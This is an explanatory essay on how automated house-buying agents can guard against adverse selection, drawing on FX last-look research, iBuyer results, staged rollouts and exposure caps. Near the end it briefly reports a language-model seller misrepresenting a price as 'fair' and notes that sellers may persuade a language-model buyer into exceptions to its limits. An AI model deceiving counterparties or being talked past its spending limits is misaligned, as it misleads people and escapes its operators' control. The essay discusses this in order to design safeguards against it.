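An agent that knows the market level can earn $833 per offer. An agent whose estimate of that level may be off by $10,000 can earn at most $417 per offer, which it does with a discount of $40,000. Up-to-date market data is therefore worth about $417 per offer to the second agent, or $12,500 a day at 30 offers a day.

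Costs also raise the break-even discount by more than their own amount. If repairs and resale cost $5,000 a house and the buyer knows the market level, the break-even discount rises by $10,000, because each extra $1,000 of discount improves the buyer's result by only $500. If costs reach $10,000, they equal the owner's gain from a quick sale, and the buyer can't profit at any price.

The rule refers to "this counterparty" because some groups know more than others. In Barzykin and colleagues' model, a dealer sorts clients into tiers, uses past markouts to estimate how far the price moves after each tier trades, and gives each tier its own quotes. The formulas are approximations that work best when the risk from informed clients is small, so they are less reliable for the most dangerous clients.

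### Offers that expire

An offer that expires sooner gives the market less time to move. Suppose the typical unseen move over four weeks is $10,000. If moves grow with the square root of time, the typical move over one week is $5,000, and the table's break-even discount drops from $30,000 to $21,340.

An offer's price is only as current as the sales data behind it, so a one-day offer based on month-old sales is already a month out of date when the owner receives it. Short deadlines also put off owners who want advice or other quotes, and they don't protect the buyer from hidden faults. A buyer could instead hold the offer open but tie its price to a published house-price index, if one is recent enough.

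### The right to refuse after acceptance

Currency dealers often reserve the right to refuse a trade after a client has accepted their price, a practice called last look. According to the Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which maintains the industry's code of conduct, the dealer checks that the request is valid and that the price is still current, then accepts or rejects the request.

*Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2018) models competing dealers who face fast traders exploiting old quotes and slower traders who don't. With a single trading venue, the dealers' right to refuse trades narrows the spread and leaves the fast traders worse off. The slower traders pay less but lose the trades that would have turned out best for them. Dealers reject fast traders more accurately when prices are trending, because a price that has just moved against a dealer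 tends to keep moving in the same direction.

Refusing trades also hurts the dealer if clients respond by trading less. Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, calculated the best policy for a dealer whose quotes are one second old when requests arrive, a deliberately long delay. Under the "symmetric" rule in the table, the dealer refuses a trade if the price has moved against it by more than a set limit, and gives the client any gain beyond the same limit if the price has moved in the dealer's favour. The score is profit adjusted for the risk of holding a large position.

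| Dealer's rule | Do refusals put clients off? | Spread (basis points) | Requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | – | 0.89 | 0% | 195.1 |
| Refuse freely | No | 0.53 | 33% | 201.7 |
| Refuse freely | Yes | 0.80 | 6% | 196.9 |
| Symmetric | No | 0.71 | 17% | 199.4 |
| Symmetric | Yes | 0.83 | 5% | 196.5 |

With no adverse selection the dealer would score 235.4, so even an unlimited right to refuse recovers only about a sixth of the loss. Most of that gain disappears once clients react, even mildly. In the table, a dealer that refused every request would lose only about 18% of them. In a similar calculation without client reactions, Barzykin found that refusing was pointless when quotes were no more than a tenth of a second old. These are results from a model, but they suggest that a dealer should update its quotes faster before it relies on refusals.

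A house buyer could use the same right by checking the market again after the owner accepts. In the earlier example, the buyer made 600 offers at a $20,000 discount, half before an unseen fall of $10,000 and half before a rise. If it cancelled every purchase after a fall, it would gain $250,000 instead of losing $500,000. But it would break its agreement with 150 of the 200 owners who had accepted, and other people would hear about it.

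The right to refuse is also easy to abuse. A dealer can wait to see which way the price moves, or use the client's request to trade ahead of the client. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (2017) advises dealers not to trade on information from a client's request while deciding whether to accept it. Later guidance, described in FX News Group's *Global Forex Exchange Committee urges fair "last look" process*, limits the dealer's review to checking price and validity. British regulators have also objected to delays longer than those checks need, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*.

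In Barzykin's model, a dealer that has refused many clients does best by narrowing its spread to win them back while becoming quicker to refuse. The symmetric rule weakens that incentive because the dealer can no longer keep all of the large price moves in its favour.

### Inspections and reasons for selling

An inspection tells the buyer some of what only the owner knew. If it halves the range of *u* and the buyer knows the market level, the best discount falls from $30,000 to $15,000. Twice as many owners accept, and the buyer still makes $5,000 per deal, so its profit per offer doubles from $833 to $1,667.

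That $833 gain would not cover a $1,000 inspection of every house before making an offer, but it would cover a $300 one. The buyer could save money by inspecting only after an owner accepts a provisional price, but it would then have to lower some prices or withdraw, with the same drawbacks as any other refusal.

Opendoor has been trying to make inspections cheaper. In its *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Kaz Nejatian described a system in which software assesses a home's condition from video and audio, followed by a standardised inspection. Assessments that used to take nearly a day took about ten minutes. The inspection remains important if owners do the filming, because they can leave out defects such as damp.

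A buyer can also ask why the owner is selling. Someone who must move for a job probably values a quick sale more. If the market level is known and a quick sale is worth $20,000 to the seller instead of $10,000, the break-even discount falls from $20,000 to $10,000.

A seller's answer is of little use unless the buyer can check it. In one negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, a language-model seller that could have accepted $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". If a house-buying agent paid more to anyone who mentioned a new job, many owners would soon claim to have one. A signed contract for the seller's next home is better evidence. So is the seller's willingness to pay for undisclosed faults, because this costs the owner of a sound house little.

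### Small first purchases

An agent entering a new market can buy a few houses, wait for the results and then decide how many more to buy. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, give a method for choosing the size of each stage. They designed it for software companies that release an update to a growing share of users.

The company sets a loss budget and the chance *δ* of exceeding it that it will tolerate. It then divides that chance among the stages so that

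1 − (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂)(1 − Δ₃)… ≤ *δ*,

where each Δ is the tolerance for one stage. With a 5% tolerance and five equal stages, each Δ is about 1%. Before each stage, the company uses the results so far to find the largest group that keeps the risk of exhausting the remaining budget within that stage's tolerance.

In a simplified example, an agent buying houses expects to break even on average. Its estimate of the average profit per house has a standard deviation of $5,000, and profits on individual houses vary around the true average with a standard deviation of $10,000. If it accepts a 1% chance of losing more than $500,000, it can start with 41 houses. If those make an average profit of $1,000 each, it can buy about 180 next.

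If they lose $2,000 each on average, the method still allows about 66 more, although the agent should now expect to lose money on them. The method limits the total loss, and Li and colleagues wanted tests to grow as quickly as that limit allowed. A house buyer also has to apply the pricing rule at each stage.

Staging is also slow. Five stages, each with a 90-day wait for resales, would take about 15 months. The calculation treats each house's result as independent once the average is known, so it understates the danger of a market-wide fall. A supplier that wants a large order can also make sure the small trial order is good.

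### Capping exposure while results are pending

The agent can set its cap by working backwards from the largest loss it can tolerate. It needs to know how many deals it would make between a change in the market and the moment it stopped buying. For a house buyer, the maximum number of offers per day is

(*T*/*L* − *k*) ÷ [*a* × (*h* + *w*)].

*T* is the largest tolerable loss and *L* is the loss per purchase if the market has changed, so the agent can afford *T*/*L* bad purchases. *k* is the number of results needed to trigger its alarm. *a* is the share of owners who accept after the change, *h* is the number of days each offer stays open, and *w* is the number of days from a purchase to its result.

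Suppose the agent can tolerate a loss of $1 million and wants protection against an unseen $10,000 fall. At a discount of $20,000 it would lose $5,000 per purchase, so it can afford 200. Its cumulative-sum rule needs 29 results on average, half of owners accept after the fall, offers stay open for five days, and resale takes 90 days. The cap is

(200 − 29) ÷ [0.5 × (5 + 90)] = 3.6 offers a day.

If independent appraisals gave equally reliable results within a week of purchase, the cap would be 28.5 offers a day, so the agent could make about eight times as many offers for the same risk.

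The agent has to use the acceptance rate after the fall in the formula. With the normal rate of 33%, it would set its cap 50% too high. The cap also depends on how large a fall the agent considers possible. After an undetected $20,000 fall, two thirds of owners would accept and each purchase would lose $10,000, so the cap based on resales would be about 1.4 offers a day, even though the alarm would need fewer results to go off. A cautious agent would also allow for the alarm taking longer than average.

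Offers count because the agent may have to honour them after it stops making new ones, as Zillow had to honour its signed contracts.

This cap covers only overpayment after the market changes. At 28.5 offers a day, the agent would normally own about 850 houses, and a price fall of $10,000 per house would reduce their total value by about $8.5 million. Quicker detection can't prevent that loss, so the agent needs a separate limit on how many houses it holds.

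A buyer can also commit less money to each house. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) describes Cash Now, More Later, a product that puts "substantially less capital at risk per home". If the later payment depends on the resale price, as the name suggests it might, the owner of a faulty house has less to gain by accepting the offer.

### Declining to trade

The agent should stop making offers when no price satisfies the rule, or when it knows too little about the current market to calculate a price that does.

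Offerpad cut its purchases when mortgage rates rose quickly in late summer 2026. *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $78.1 million, compared with a forecast of $90 million to $100 million. Slower home sales also contributed to the shortfall. The rise in rates was public, so Offerpad could react to it without predicting house prices. It is unknown whether the homes it didn't buy would have lost money.

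An agent that stops making offers also stops learning how owners respond to them. It can instead keep making a few, with a small fixed budget for losses.

### Training against hostile markets

A developer can also try to prepare an agent for bad conditions before it trades. In *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, Yang and Xu (2026) trained simulated market makers against a program that chose market conditions to make them lose money. For comparison, they trained others on randomly chosen conditions, then tested each market maker in 19 simulated markets. The figures below are average results in the worst 10% of runs, after small penalties for holding stock.

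| Test market | Random training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Orders arrive in bursts | 15.2 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
| Thin and rising, with bursts and price impact | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

Adversarial training alone beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets. Yang and Xu suggest that the opponent kept returning to a few bad conditions, so the market maker had too little exposure to the others. The version with memory, which tracks the order of recent events, beat random training in 18 markets.

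That version's opponent could also vary more conditions, and Yang and Xu did not test random training with memory. Memory may therefore account for most of the improvement, whether or not the agent trains against an opponent. The test markets stayed within the range of conditions that the opponent could choose from during training. Although trades could move the price against the market maker, no simulated trader waited for an out-of-date quote. The results are useful evidence about coping with known kinds of bad market, but they don't show that an agent trained this way can handle an unfamiliar kind or a better informed counterparty.

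### When caution makes the selection worse

A wider margin can drive out the counterparties who make an agent profitable. Suppose 60% of owners know no more about their houses than the agent does, and the market level is known. At a discount of $10,000, these owners find a quick sale barely worthwhile, and the agent makes an average of $6,250 a deal. At $11,000 they all refuse, so only well-informed owners accept, and the agent loses an average of $4,500 a deal.

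Nejatian made this argument on Opendoor's earnings call, saying that owners who accept a very low offer are "people who know things that you don't know". Opendoor bought 1,169 homes in the third quarter of 2025, down from 3,504 a year earlier, according to its *Q3 2025 Open House*. The company began raising its offers in October. In the table, contribution margin is Opendoor's measure of profit after the direct costs of holding and selling homes.

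| Quarter | Homes purchased | Contribution margin | Homes on the market for over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,169 | 2.2% | 51% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,706 | 1.0% | 33% |
| January–March 2026 | 2,474 | 4.4% | 10% |
| April–June 2026 | 4,378 | 5.8% | 9% |

Opendoor bought almost four times as many homes and made a higher margin, which fits Nejatian's argument. But it also changed its inspections, cleared old inventory and resold homes faster, and spring is usually a good season. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 4.4%. The company still had a net loss of $162 million in the second quarter of 2026, and its shares fell about 13% after it filed its next results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

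An agent that never loses money on a purchase may be missing most of its potential profit. With the same mix of owners, an agent using a $30,000 discount never pays more than a house is worth, but it earns only $333 per offer. With a $10,000 discount, it loses money on 42% of its purchases but earns $5,000 per offer. An agent should therefore track its profit per offer as well as per deal.

Cautious buyers also make it harder for owners of good items to sell. In one example by Durvasula and Roughgarden, an item is equally likely to be high or low quality, and only the seller knows which. Some sellers of good items would like to ask for less, but buyers would then suspect poor quality. These sellers therefore have to charge enough that sellers of poor items wouldn't copy them, and fewer items sell. In the equilibrium Durvasula and Roughgarden work out, a third of the possible gains from trade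 are lost.

Charging different groups different prices can be unfair, because the uninformed members of a group that is charged more pay for the informed ones. It can also be illegal. American lenders may not consider an applicant's race or sex, and a postcode can stand in for race even when the software has no data on race. A rule based on the trade itself is easier to defend. Cartea and colleagues describe last look as a response to a type of strategy, not to a type of trader, since the same institution may use several strategies. Similarly, a house buyer can base its price on the inspection and the age of its data, and apply the same rule to every owner.

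### Who may override the rule

Human correction helps most when the person knows something the model doesn't, such as that the house smells of damp, and much less when the person looks at the same data and feels that the offer should be higher. If the shareholders' account of Project Ketchup is right, Zillow raised offers manually to meet a purchase target.

The people who can raise offers or exposure caps should therefore not have a target for the number of purchases. Each increase should have a written reason and an expiry date, so that a correction for a fast spring market doesn't continue into a slow summer. Almost anyone should be able to pause buying, because a needless pause is relatively cheap. In the worked example, a day without offers costs at most $25,000 in lost profit, while a day of buying after an undetected fall in prices costs $75,000.

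Owners' complaints give reviewers a biased sample of the model's mistakes. An owner whose house the model undervalues may send photographs of a new roof, but one whose house it overvalues will quietly accept the offer. A company that reviews only complaints will raise offers but never lower them. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of accepted offers before the company is bound by them.

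Opendoor used to involve up to 11 employees in closing a purchase contract. By November 2025, many of its purchases involved one, whose job was to "audit the machine", Nejatian said in Opendoor's call. He did not say how often the auditor changed a price or whether the changes helped. A company can find out by recording every correction the auditor proposes, applying a random half of them, and comparing the resale prices with both the machine's and the auditor's estimates.

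A language-model agent needs limits that it can't change, because a seller may talk it into an exception. The software that releases payments can enforce the price limit and the exposure cap, much as mandatory price checks restrained Anthropic's shopkeeping agent. To exceed either limit, the agent should have to ask a person who hasn't been talking to the seller.
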